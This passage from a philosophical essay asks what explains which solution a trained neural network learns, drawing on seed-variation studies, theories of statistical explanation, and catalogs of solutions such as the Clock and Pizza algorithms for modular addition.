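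The view is much weaker where the networks agree. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count parentheses. A detailed history of one of these networks would show how it came to count, but not that the others did too. Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, identify a widespread assumption that, other things being equal, a more fine-grained explanation is always better. They quote the social theorist Jon Elster, for whom "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". The one-layer networks are a good reason to doubt this assumption. Jackson and Pettit defend the "ecumenical" position that coarser explanations can supply information that finer ones lack.

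Some philosophers go further in the other direction and treat robustness as part of what makes an explanation good. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski write that good explanations make their outcomes "necessary or at least less contingent". But Lewis argues convincingly that a good explanation should show that an event had to happen only if it did have to happen. Network 17 could easily have learned a hierarchical rule, so an explanation that made its linear rule look inevitable would be worse because it would be wrong.

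Some outcomes need both kinds of explanation. Brigandt notes that temperature influences the ratio of males to females among crocodile embryos, but each embryo reliably follows one path or the other, and feedback between molecular signals keeps it there. Training may sometimes work similarly. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the runs that were stable during training ended close to one rule or the other. If an early event pushes such a run toward the linear rule and later training keeps it there, the actual sequence explains which rule the network reached, and a robust process explains why it stayed. *Explanatory Pluralism in Paleobiology* similarly argues that some evolutionary trends have two correct explanations. One traces the forces that acted on each species, while the other treats the trend as random spread away from a limit, as when a group that starts near the smallest possible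 body size can only spread upward.

### Whether an explanation has to transfer

An obvious objection to the token view is that science aims at knowledge that carries over from one case to the next, and the history of network 17 may be useless for understanding network 18, let alone a larger model trained on other data. *Understanding interests and causal explanation* cites several philosophers who have observed that explanations in the advanced sciences are mostly of generalizations. It accepts that no single fact is of interest to pure theory for its own sake, but argues that explaining single facts is still legitimate, because the ultimate test of a theory is whether it applies to them.

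Defenders of the token view can add that an explanation doesn't have to transfer to other cases, although transfer is a virtue in a theory. An investigator who traces a crash to a bald tire and an icy corner has explained it, even if no other crash ever happens the same way. The objection is also overstated, because the update rule is the same in every run, though the account of which heads and batches mattered may not carry over.

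This reply shows that token histories can explain, but not whether they are worth the effort. *Story telling* reserves the word "narrative" for trajectories that are of interest in their own right, which it says the trajectory of an abandoned car rusting into the soil usually is not. The trajectory of a network that millions of people use clearly is. One of a hundred small networks in a laboratory is usually more like the car, and researchers care about it mainly as a sample.

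The objection does raise a real difficulty about evidence. Claiming that a biased attention head made network 17 linear implies that the network would probably have been hierarchical without the head. The original run cannot show this, because the head was there throughout. Sometimes a theory already supplies the answer. For modular addition, one theorem predicts from the initial weights which of several wave frequencies a network will come to rely on. Without such a theory, the researcher has to change the head and train again. On the token view, the new runs can count as evidence about the old one. But the researcher then needs at least a small generalization, covering runs that start close to where network 17 did, to support an explanation of network 17 alone.

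## The view that the distribution over runs is what gets explained

Training more networks to understand network 17 produces a population of networks, and on a second view, that population is what needs explaining. An etiological account of training then explains the distribution of outcomes by showing which features of the recipe set its proportions, and network 17 is a single draw from that distribution. Machine-learning researchers seldom put the view in these terms, but Biderman and colleagues come close to it when they argue for studying training.

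### Choosing what to explain

Researchers in every science have to decide what to explain and what to take for granted. Biderman and colleagues give the example of heredity: one can say that children inherit eye color, or that they inherit genes controlling the proteins that determine it. Treating the details of each seed as noise is a similar decision, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often make it without noticing.

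The main reason for choosing to explain the distribution over runs is that an account of the training process applies to every network the process produces, while an account of one set of weights applies only to those weights. Biderman and colleagues consider the claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects. They cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across model sizes and stages of training while the particular neurons involved change considerably. The claim about neuron 347 might then be true of only one network, for only part of its training. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a theory has to describe mechanisms at a level that does not vary in this way.

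In question formation, though, even the high-level rule varies from seed to seed. The runs share no single mechanism, so the most general fact left to explain is the proportion of runs that learn each rule. This is probably the best argument for the view, since it applies where the token view looked strongest.

Another argument for this view is practical. Developers control the distribution, because they choose the data and the settings before knowing how any particular run will turn out. In the invented example, a developer who knows that the recipe gives a linear network one time in five can calculate that three runs have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one hierarchical network (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992). The developer could not get that number from the history of network 17. That history would help to lower the share of linear networks only if many of the others had the same cause.

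Biderman and colleagues answer skeptics who say that the randomness of training rules out any theory of it. They point out that thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics all use statistics to deal successfully with highly random processes. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle which statistics to use. Researchers who treat the seed as noise may be inclined to average over it, and an average can describe a training recipe badly.

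### Two hundred seeds at every size

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a dispute about why language models' performance on some tasks stays poor as the models grow and then jumps, even though their loss usually falls smoothly. One camp holds that models gain the ability by reaching a certain size. Another holds that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Both camps usually argue from curves with a single run at each size, which would not show how much runs of the same size vary.

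Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. In a second task, the networks had to count from one given number to another. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers and the test sequences had 60. The researchers varied the networks' depth and width separately, and at each size they used 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting.

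At many sizes, the scores on the longer problems were *bimodal*, forming one high cluster and one low cluster. This explains why scores jumped suddenly with size for some seeds and climbed steadily for others. On the counting task, seed 93's curve had the sharpest jump and seed 205's was the closest to a straight line. Zhao and colleagues point out that sharing a seed doesn't meaningfully connect networks of different sizes. Seed 93's curve is therefore a series of separate draws, one from each size's distribution, and it jumps where a draw from the low cluster happens to precede one from the high cluster.

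In the addition task, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs, except for a sharper change between two and three layers.

Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose that successful runs always score 90%, failed runs always score 10%, and the share of successes rises by a fifth with each increase in size:

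| Network size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score (mode) | One run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 42% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 74% | 90% | 90% |

The mean rises by 16 points at every step, although no network scores 42% or 58%. The mode stays the same from size 1 to size 2, then jumps by 80 points at size 3. The last column shows one of many curves that a researcher with a single run per size might see, all produced by the same smoothly changing probability. About 54% of such curves would have one clean jump, which could come at any of the three steps, and about 39% would fall at least once as the networks grew.

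The distributions sometimes changed abruptly as the networks grew. In the smallest networks, no run could add the longer numbers. Highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, and at first they were in the minority. Zhao and colleagues treat this point as the minimum capacity for the task. A study with one run per size would probably miss it and report the larger size at which most runs succeed.

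They also checked whether the two clusters were an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. For each test problem, they took the loss on the token (here, a piece of the written answer) that the network predicted worst, and then averaged over problems:

error(f, X) = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ L(f(x₀…ᵢ₋₁), xᵢ)

Here f is the network, X is the set of test problems, and L is the loss on token i given the tokens before it. This quantity changes continuously with the network's predictions and has no pass/fail threshold, yet the addition networks still fell into clusters. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a separate bump in the settings where the accuracy scores were most clearly split.

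The counting task gave another reason to distrust the mean. As the networks grew wider, their mean accuracy first fell and then rose, even though the runs that scored above 50% kept improving throughout. The mean dipped because fewer runs succeeded. To take invented numbers again, if the share of successes falls from 80% to 50% while their average score rises from 85% to 95%, and failures score zero, the mean drops from 68% to 47.5%. An explanation of why wider networks count worse would therefore not apply to the successful runs.

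### Language models and grammar

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. For the version with half a billion weights, they repeated this with 80 random reinitializations for each proportion of MMLU questions in the mixture.

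When the questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 80 models scored near 0%, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10% there were two clusters, one still near zero and one at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or better. A version three times as large did so already at the 10% share. (The paper gives the number of runs per mixture for this version as 80 in one place and 20 in another.)

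The clusters at the 10% share also appeared in the loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). But the loss on the training data had one smooth peak across the 80 runs. This agrees with the earlier evidence that seeds matter little for ordinary performance, and it means the two clusters do not merely reflect ordinary training noise.

These runs are weaker evidence about language models than the small networks are about addition. Training a large model from scratch 80 times costs too much, so every run started from the same pretrained model with only its top layers replaced. The results describe what happens when one network relearns a skill from slightly different starting points. Full pretraining runs with different seeds would also differ in the lower layers, and their outcomes might vary more or less than these did.

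For grammar, the researchers did train from scratch, using the question-formation task with 80 seeds per configuration and 600,000 steps, twice as many as Qin and colleagues had used. When 10% of the copied sentences were center-embedded, the kind that favors the hierarchical rule, some networks scored 0% on the OOD test and others between 80% and 100%. Some seeds still led to the linear rule when all of them were center-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the center-embedded sentences may not have been diverse enough.

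Network depth changed the shape of the distribution. When 90% of the sentences were center-embedded, three-layer networks formed one cluster around 70%, and few of them applied either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. A mean of 70% could therefore come from either the shallow networks or a mixture of deep ones that each apply one rule consistently.

Some of the grammar results do not fit the claim that sudden jumps conceal gradual changes in probability. Mean OOD accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80% when the share of center-embedded sentences reached 10%, so the proportion of successful networks must have risen steeply too. A finer series of mixtures might show a smooth but rapid rise. For now, the addition and counting results support the claim best.

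All these experiments show how the distribution depends on network size and the mix of data. They provide less evidence about why a given recipe produces its particular split. Zhao and colleagues propose that abilities compete for limited room in a small network and that the initial weights and data order influence which win, but they did not measure this competition directly.

### Whether the split explains network 17

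Even if a theory of training explained why 20 of the 100 networks are linear, it might not explain why network 17 is one of them. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a theory that gives an outcome a low probability can explain that outcome when it happens.

Hempel thought it could not. According to Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, Hempel recognized two kinds of statistical explanation. One deduces a narrow statistical regularity from broader ones, as a theory that derived the 80–20 split would. The other applies a statistical law to a single event, and it succeeds only if the law makes the event probable enough to expect with "practical certainty". A probability of 0.2 clearly fails this test, so on this view network 17 has no explanation. Even the hierarchical network 18, with a probability of 0.8, would probably fail.

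Hempel also required the explanation to use the narrowest relevant class that current knowledge allows. Suppose researchers found that 95% of runs learn the linear rule when the initial weights contain a head biased toward the first auxiliary, and that network 17 started with such a head. Its linear rule would then be expected, and Hempel's account could explain it. But the explanation would depend on a detail of network 17's own history, the kind that the distribution view set aside as noise.

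*Probable Explanation* (Mellor 1976) defends the high-probability requirement while accepting most criticisms of Hempel. In one of its examples, a coin's fairness explains why ten tosses include some tails, because it makes that result very likely. The recipe can similarly explain why at least one of the hundred networks is linear. If each independent run has a one-in-five chance of producing a linear network, the probability that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. The recipe made it practically certain that some network would be linear, though network 17 itself had only a one-in-five chance.

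Richard Jeffrey rejected Hempel's requirement. He held that in statistical cases we understand the process, and that the explanation is the same whatever the outcome. On this view, the explanation for network 17 is that training with this recipe produces linear networks a fifth of the time, and the explanation for network 18 is the same. Jeffrey thought it was a stretch to call this knowing *why* the outcome was what it was, except when the outcome was so probable that anyone making a decision could treat it as certain.

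Railton agrees with Jeffrey that probable and improbable outcomes are equally explicable but sees no reason for the exception. If a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black, it would be odd if we could explain why it stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Each red stop is also as improbable as the black one, so on Hempel's account nobody could explain why the wheel stopped exactly where it did, even though it can land on red only by stopping at one of the red stops. Similarly, each hierarchical network has its own exact weights, which were extremely improbable before training began.

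Salmon also held that the size of the probability does not matter. In his statistical-relevance model, an explanation cites the factors that change an outcome's probability and gives the correct value, high or low. *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* (Woodward 2025) discusses at length the awkward consequence that the same circumstances can explain an outcome on one occasion and an incompatible outcome on another. Salmon admitted that the principle forbidding this is intuitive, but he rejected it. In the example, the recipe explains why network 17 is linear and, equally well, why network 18 is not.

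### Railton's account applied to a training run

Railton gives the most detailed account of how a low probability could explain an outcome. His main example is an atom of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle during some short interval. These atoms last for billions of years on average, so the event was extremely unlikely. But quantum mechanics implies that the particle always has a small, definite probability of passing through the energy barrier around the nucleus. On Railton's account, we explain why the decay "improbably took place" by deriving this probability and adding that the decay did occur.

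For network 17, an explanation of this form would have four steps:

1. A theory of training implies that every run of this recipe has a probability of 0.2 of producing a linear network.
2. Network 17 came from a run of this recipe.
3. Network 17 therefore had a probability of 0.2 of becoming linear.
4. It did become linear.

The last step does not follow from the others, and Railton does not intend it to, because a chance outcome might not have happened.

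Nobody can currently supply the first step. Railton requires a probability derived from a theory of the process, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted how often runs succeed. The step may also be false. Suppose half of all possible initial weights lead to a linear network 35% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The average is 20%, but no run has a 20% chance of producing a linear network once its initial weights are fixed. Railton considers a similar case, in which uranium atoms come in two undetected types with different decay rates. A single average rate would accurately predict the behavior of large samples but would be false of every atom in them. Since initial weights do affect which rule a network learns, this is a serious problem for applying the recipe's overall proportion to a single network.

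Railton also insists that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance", and it is debatable whether the outcome of a run with a fixed pseudo-random seed happens by chance.

### Whether large probabilities explain better

Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that a theory explains an outcome better when it makes that outcome more probable, and uses the history of statistical physics as evidence. When a partition in a box is removed, the gas behind it spreads through the whole box, and statistical mechanics makes this overwhelmingly probable. Physicists counted such events in the theory's favor. Strevens reasons that if the theory could explain equally well a gas that stayed where it was, that event should have counted in its favor too, but it would not have. Strevens concludes that improbable outcomes can be explained, but less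 well. The recipe would therefore explain network 18 fairly well and network 17 rather poorly.

Clatterbuck (2020) replies in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* that theories in biology won acceptance because they gave correct probabilities, whether high or low. One example is Mendel's theory of inheritance. In a simple version, two brown-eyed parents who each carry the gene for blue eyes have a one-in-four chance of a blue-eyed child. Putting that chance at 0.9 would not make a rival theory better. Likewise, a theory of training that correctly predicts a 20% share of linear networks is no worse for the low figure than one that correctly predicts a 99% share for some other recipe.

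Clatterbuck seems right about how to judge theories, but Woodward argues that observed frequencies can support a claim about probabilities even if those probabilities do not explain any individual event. Woodward thinks they never do. A good explanation identifies what its target depends on, and so shows how the target would have differed under different conditions. Quantum mechanics shows how the probability that a particle crosses a barrier changes with the particle's energy and the barrier's height, but not whether a particular particle would still have crossed. Similarly, if the chance of a linear network had been 0.1 instead of 0.2, network 17 might or might not have been linear.

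On Woodward's view, the recipe does not explain even the observed count. It explains why each run has a 0.2 probability of producing a linear network, but not why this batch of 100 runs produced 20 of them rather than 17 or 23. At that probability, the chance of getting exactly 20 is only about 10%.

### What the view has to concede

The distribution view is strongest when combined with Woodward's conclusion about single outcomes. That version fits the experiments closely, since Zhao and colleagues varied depth, width and data and measured how the proportions changed. It also avoids the claim that one recipe explains both why network 17 is linear and why network 18 is not. Jeffrey, Salmon and Railton can say that the recipe accounts for network 17 as well as it accounts for any other network, but that answer is the same for every network in the batch, so it doesn't explain why these two differ.

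How much this concession matters depends on who wants the explanation. It doesn't affect a developer who wants fewer linear networks, because the developer only needs to know what the proportion depends on. Nor does it affect a researcher who uses data attribution to estimate how retraining on different examples would change the results. A company whose customers are complaining about network 17 has more reason to be dissatisfied, because it needs an explanation of that particular network.

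That company can still learn something from the recipe. Woodward discusses a standard example in which a patient develops paresis, a disease that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about a quarter of them. The syphilis explains the paresis despite the low probability, because the patient would not have fallen ill without it. The probability itself is not part of the explanation. The ambiguous training questions play a similar role for network 17. If the questions had included many like the one about the singing bird, with correct answers, a network using the linear rule would have kept making errors, and training would almost certainly have pushed it toward something else. The ambiguity of the data therefore explains why network 17 is linear when a run on better data would not have been.

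## The view that the explanation shows which solutions are possible

An account of training can explain only how the recipe could produce a linear network at all, without explaining network 17 or the 80–20 split. On this view, researchers who train many networks are building a catalog of the solutions that training can reach, and each entry gives a how-possibly explanation. People who compile such catalogs seldom describe them this way, so the view is a reconstruction from their work. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes close to it in proposing that interpretability researchers should map the whole range of algorithms networks learn for a task, not just single solutions.

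Zhong and colleagues trained small Transformers on modular addition. They found two algorithms they could describe in detail, Clock and Pizza, and many networks they could not explain.

### How Clock adds 3 and 4

A network that adds modulo p takes two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. The answer with the highest logit is its output. The network represents each number t by an embedding, a list of values that training sets along with the other weights. In both Clock and Pizza, the embeddings place the numbers around a circle:

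E_t = (cos(w_k t), sin(w_k t)), where w_k = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face. With k = 5 they are 150° apart, so the numbers occupy the same twelve positions in a different order.

Clock adds the two angles. The number 3 sits at 90°, the point (0, 1), and 4 sits at 120°, which is about (−0.5, 0.866). The network has only these coordinates to work with, but two trigonometric identities turn them into the coordinates of the sum:

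cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = 0 × (−0.5) − 1 × 0.866 = −0.866

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5

This is the point at 210°, and 210/30 = 7. The last step compares that point with the position of each possible answer c:

Q_Clock(a, b, c) = cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The logit is 1 for the correct answer, 7, and 0.866 for its neighbors, 6 and 8.

The identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this, and Nanda and colleagues had already found Clock in a Transformer with ordinary attention.

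### How Pizza does it without multiplying

One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, Model A, had its attention fixed so that every input always got the same weight. It therefore had no easy way to multiply its inputs, yet it learned to add perfectly. Their explanation is that it averages the two points instead. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels of the two main networks, but the measurements clearly identify Model A as the Pizza network and Model B, which has ordinary attention, as the Clock network.)

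The midpoint of (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.866) is (−0.25, 0.933). It lies inside the circle, 0.966 from the center, at an angle of 105°, halfway between 90° and 120°. Doubling this angle gives 210°, which is again the position of 7.

Doubling also works for pairs whose midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle. The numbers 9 and 10 sum to 7 modulo 12 too, but their midpoint is at 285°, directly opposite 105°. Twice 285° is 570°, the same angle as 210°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on a single line through the center, and the region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which is where the name comes from.

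A network can double an angle using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and a similar formula gives sin 2t. A layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For the midpoint at 105°, this shortcut gives a doubled angle of about 207° instead of 210°, which is still closest to 7. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how trained Pizza networks get closer to the exact value. Each unit contributes something like one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total area is proportional to cos(w_k(a + b − c)). They confirmed this account on another 150 Transformers.

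### The problem of opposite points

Pizza fails when the two inputs are opposite each other. On the 12-hour circle, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the center, which has no angle to double. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint but different sums, so the network cannot distinguish the three pairs. Clock works for these inputs because it adds the angles, and 30° plus 210° is 240°, the position of 8.

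The weakness appears in Pizza's logits as an extra factor, which is the midpoint's distance from the center:

Q_Pizza(a, b, c) = |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The further apart the inputs are on the circle, the smaller the lead of the correct answer over its neighbors:

| Pair (p = 12, k = 1) | Correct answer | Clock: logit and lead | Pizza: logit and lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 1, ahead by 0.134 | 0.966, ahead by 0.129 |
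| 1 and 6 | 7 | 1, ahead by 0.134 | 0.259, ahead by 0.035 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1, ahead by 0.134 | 0, no lead |

A network can get around this by adding up logits from circles of several frequencies, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. This would never fully work on a 12-hour clock, because 1 and 7 are opposite on every circle with an odd frequency. They coincide on every circle with an even frequency, but so do 2 and 8, so the network could not distinguish between those two answers.

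Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, an odd number, so no two inputs are exactly opposite on any circle. The three main circles in Model A had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Inputs 1 and 27 are almost opposite on the first circle, where the extra factor is only 0.03, but on the other two it is 0.53 and 0.34, enough to give the right answer a clear lead. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and removed the rest of the embeddings, but was 91.4% when they kept three.

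Model A also had three companion circles, with frequencies twice those of the main circles. Doubling the frequency brings nearly opposite inputs close together, so the companion circles work best where the main ones fail. Zhong and colleagues thought they contributed little to the answers. Yip and colleagues found that Pizza networks do use them to compensate for these failures, which also explains why the networks' logits look more like Clock's than the Pizza formula predicts.

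### Telling Clock and Pizza networks apart

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the algorithms into two measurements that a program can make on any trained network. *Gradient symmetricity* compares the effect of small changes to each input's embedding. Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The measurement is the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the two gradients, over a sample S of inputs and possible answers:

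s = (1/|S|) Σ sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b)

It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

*Distance irrelevance* measures how much the logit of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies over all pairs:

q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L(i, i + d)) / (standard deviation of all L(i, j))

L(i, j) is the network's logit for the correct answer on inputs i and j. In a Pizza network, this logit depends largely on the difference between the inputs, so q is low, typically between 0 and 0.4. In a Clock network, q is typically between 0.4 and 1. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

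When the two measurements disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out Clock. They also compared the formulas directly with Model A's logits, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. Some networks seem to be hybrids, with some circles working like Clock and others like Pizza. Researchers also dispute whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms or variants of one.

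### Networks without circles

Most of the networks fit neither description. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if the main directions of its embeddings matched pure waves almost exactly, scoring at least 99.5% on a scale they defined. Only 34.31% of the one-layer Transformers passed, as did 9.95% of the networks with two layers, 11.55% of those with three and 6.08% of those with four.

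In some of the others, the embeddings formed a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these for future work. They therefore explained two solutions well, but a large share of the networks remains unexplained, and how varied their solutions are is unknown. The 34.31% is also not the rate for any single recipe, because the networks differed in width and in how much attention they could use.

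### Catalogs of recurrent networks

Neuroscientists perhaps have the clearest use for a catalog of possible solutions. They train recurrent networks, whose activity at each time step feeds into the next, on tasks like those they give animals, and treat each solution as a hypothesis about how a brain might do the task. If training always produces the same solution, they have only one hypothesis to compare with their brain recordings.

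*Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) starts with a network of two neurons and four weights. Its activity had to move from the point (1, 0) to the point (0, 1) in ten units of time. The task did not specify what should happen afterwards. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks from random starting weights and found three kinds of solution. In one, the activity settles at a stable point near the target. In another, it circles near the target indefinitely, and in the third, it passes through the target and then fades to zero.

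They then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 neurons each, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives a "ready" pulse and then a "set" pulse, and has to wait for the same interval again before producing a "go" pulse. One network started counting down from the longest interval in training as soon as it received "ready". When "set" arrived, it jumped back to an earlier point in the same countdown. Another network used separate patterns of activity for the two waits. Both did the task well, but the first network could produce "go" before receiving "set" when the interval was longer than any in training.

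Turner and colleagues sorted the networks by reducing each one to a small diagram showing which states of activity lead to which others and how each input changes the state. The 400 networks for the timing task produced only a handful of different diagrams, four of which were common. Together, the diagrams form a catalog of the solutions that shows how each one works.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked on a larger scale, with 3,400 networks, but did not sort them into kinds. They measured how much networks differ in their weights (after matching up the neurons as well as possible), in how their activity changes over time, and in their errors on longer trials than those in training. They then tested how four factors affect the differences:

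| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| More change to internal features in training | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The first row fits Cao and Yamins's earlier proposal that harder tasks leave fewer ways to succeed. It also shows that the range of solutions can shrink at one level of description while growing at another. But none of these measurements gives the number of solutions, because the same average difference could come from two tight clusters of solutions or one broad cluster. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study tasks with several distinct kinds of solution, and they leave open whether their four factors would make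 some kinds more likely than others.

### Solutions that ordinary training did not find

Training many networks can also produce the same solution every time. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, using ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On every task, all 40 learned the solution that earlier studies had reported. In one task, the network must remember whether the last pulse on each of three channels was up or down. The standard solution has a stable resting point for each of the eight combinations, with the points arranged like the corners of a cube.

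Qian and Pehlevan then changed the objective. They trained a second network to do the task while keeping its activity different from that of the first:

L′ = L + λ S(R₂, R₁)

L is the ordinary loss, R₁ and R₂ are the activities of the two networks (excluding the part that directly drives the output), S measures how well R₂ predicts R₁, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third network then had to differ from the first two, and each later network from all those before it. On the three-channel task, the second network held its memories in oscillating activity and had no stable resting points at the corners. Its outputs were slightly less accurate than the standard network's, but some of the alternative networks did better than the standard ones when the inputs were very noisy.

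In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (2026), the same two researchers went further and wrote down some solutions without training any network to find them. They chose a task simple enough to analyze with algebra. A network receives a number z and has to output it after a delay τ. For a network with recurrent weights W, input weights b and output weights c, every solution has to satisfy one equation:

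cᵀ e^((−I + W)τ) b = 1

Many settings of the weights satisfy it. At one extreme, the network holds the number in a single slowly fading pattern of activity, which keeps the weights small but the activity high throughout the delay. At the other extreme, the neurons form a long chain that passes the signal along and amplifies it just in time for the output. A chain needs large weights and is more sensitive to noise, but its total activity can be close to the theoretical minimum, which is proportional to τ/N for a network of N neurons.

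### Existing, being reachable and having been reached

These studies support three different claims, which are easy to confuse because the word "possible" can describe all of them. The weakest is that a solution exists, meaning that some setting of the weights would carry it out. A stronger claim is that a particular recipe can reach it from at least one seed. The strongest is that training did reach it in a particular network. Each claim implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones.

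| Solution | How the researchers obtained it | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza (Zhong and colleagues) | Ordinary training | Training reached it in Model A |
| Three ways to hit a target (Turner and colleagues) | Ordinary training of 10,000 networks | Training reached each of them |
| Memory for three channels in oscillations (Qian and Pehlevan) | Training with a penalty for similarity | It exists, and the modified recipe can reach it |
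| A long amplifying chain (Qian and Pehlevan) | Construction by hand | It exists |

Showing that a recipe cannot reach a solution is much harder than showing that it can. If each of 40 runs had a 5% chance of producing oscillating memories, the chance of seeing none would still be about 13% (0.95⁴⁰). Even if the recipes in the 2025 study never produce such memories, ordinary training can produce them on a different task. Turner and colleagues found that it sometimes did so when the network had to compare two pulses separated by a delay.

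*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) describes 20 networks trained with the same setup to switch between four rhythms. The networks switched in three ways: by bringing in different neurons, by shifting their overall level of activity, or by changing the timing between neurons so that some rhythms cancelled out. The mechanism used for a given switch varied from run to run, but in all 20 networks the slowest rhythm used its own group of neurons. This suggests that the setup limits which solutions training can produce, though 20 runs cannot prove it.

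### Whether a how-possibly explanation is unfinished

The philosopher William Dray introduced how-possibly explanations in a 1957 book about history. In one of his examples, a radio listener hears that a baseball player has caught a ball far above anyone's reach. The listener wonders how, then learns that the player climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. Dray considered such an explanation complete because it removes the reason for thinking the event impossible, even if it doesn't show that the event was likely.

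In 1990, by contrast, Robert Brandon treated how-possibly explanations in evolutionary biology as incomplete versions of ordinary explanations. Such an explanation might describe how natural selection could have produced a trait, without enough evidence that it did. In his view, biologists could complete the explanation by finding the missing evidence.

The work on modular addition contains both kinds. Clock needs multiplication, and Model A had no easy way to multiply, so it was puzzling how it could add at all. Pizza solves that puzzle in Dray's way, and information about other seeds would not make the solution more complete. Zhong and colleagues also conjecture that Model A's three main circles had an advantage in the initial weights, that the companion circles formed early in training to handle nearly opposite inputs, and that weight decay later reduced the companion circles' role. This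 is a how-possibly explanation of Brandon's kind. Examining saved copies of the network from different stages of training could confirm or refute it.

*Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) similarly divides how-possibly explanations into those that remove an apparent impossibility, those that are potential explanations, and those that are partial explanations, and argues that all three have a place in science. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, distinguishes how-possibly from how-actually explanations by whether they support a claim about what could explain something or about what does explain it. A model is only evidence for these claims. This fits Model A well, since the same measurements are evidence that Pizza is how Model A actually adds and that Pizza is one way a network with fixed attention could add.

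Whether a solution is possible depends on what one holds fixed. Patrick Forber distinguishes global constraints on biological possibility from local ones. For neural networks, one could hold fixed only the architecture, which permits an amplifying chain, or the full training recipe, which may never produce one.

The level of detail matters too. In *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, Bokulich (2014) argues that whether a computer simulation that reproduces the striped vegetation of some dry regions explains the real stripes depends partly on how abstractly one describes the pattern. Similarly, "it averages points on circles" could be an established explanation of a network while how its units double the angle remains a conjecture. That was roughly the position with Pizza before Yip and colleagues' work.

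Philosophers also disagree about whether how-possibly explanations give any understanding. Verreault-Julien and Grüne-Yanoff's *Understanding and how-possibly explanations* tries to reconcile the two sides, partly by arguing that a how-possibly explanation can be a correct explanation. The amplifying chain is a good example, because the account of how it stores a number is true of any network with those weights, whether or not ordinary training ever produces one.

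### Whether a catalog only describes

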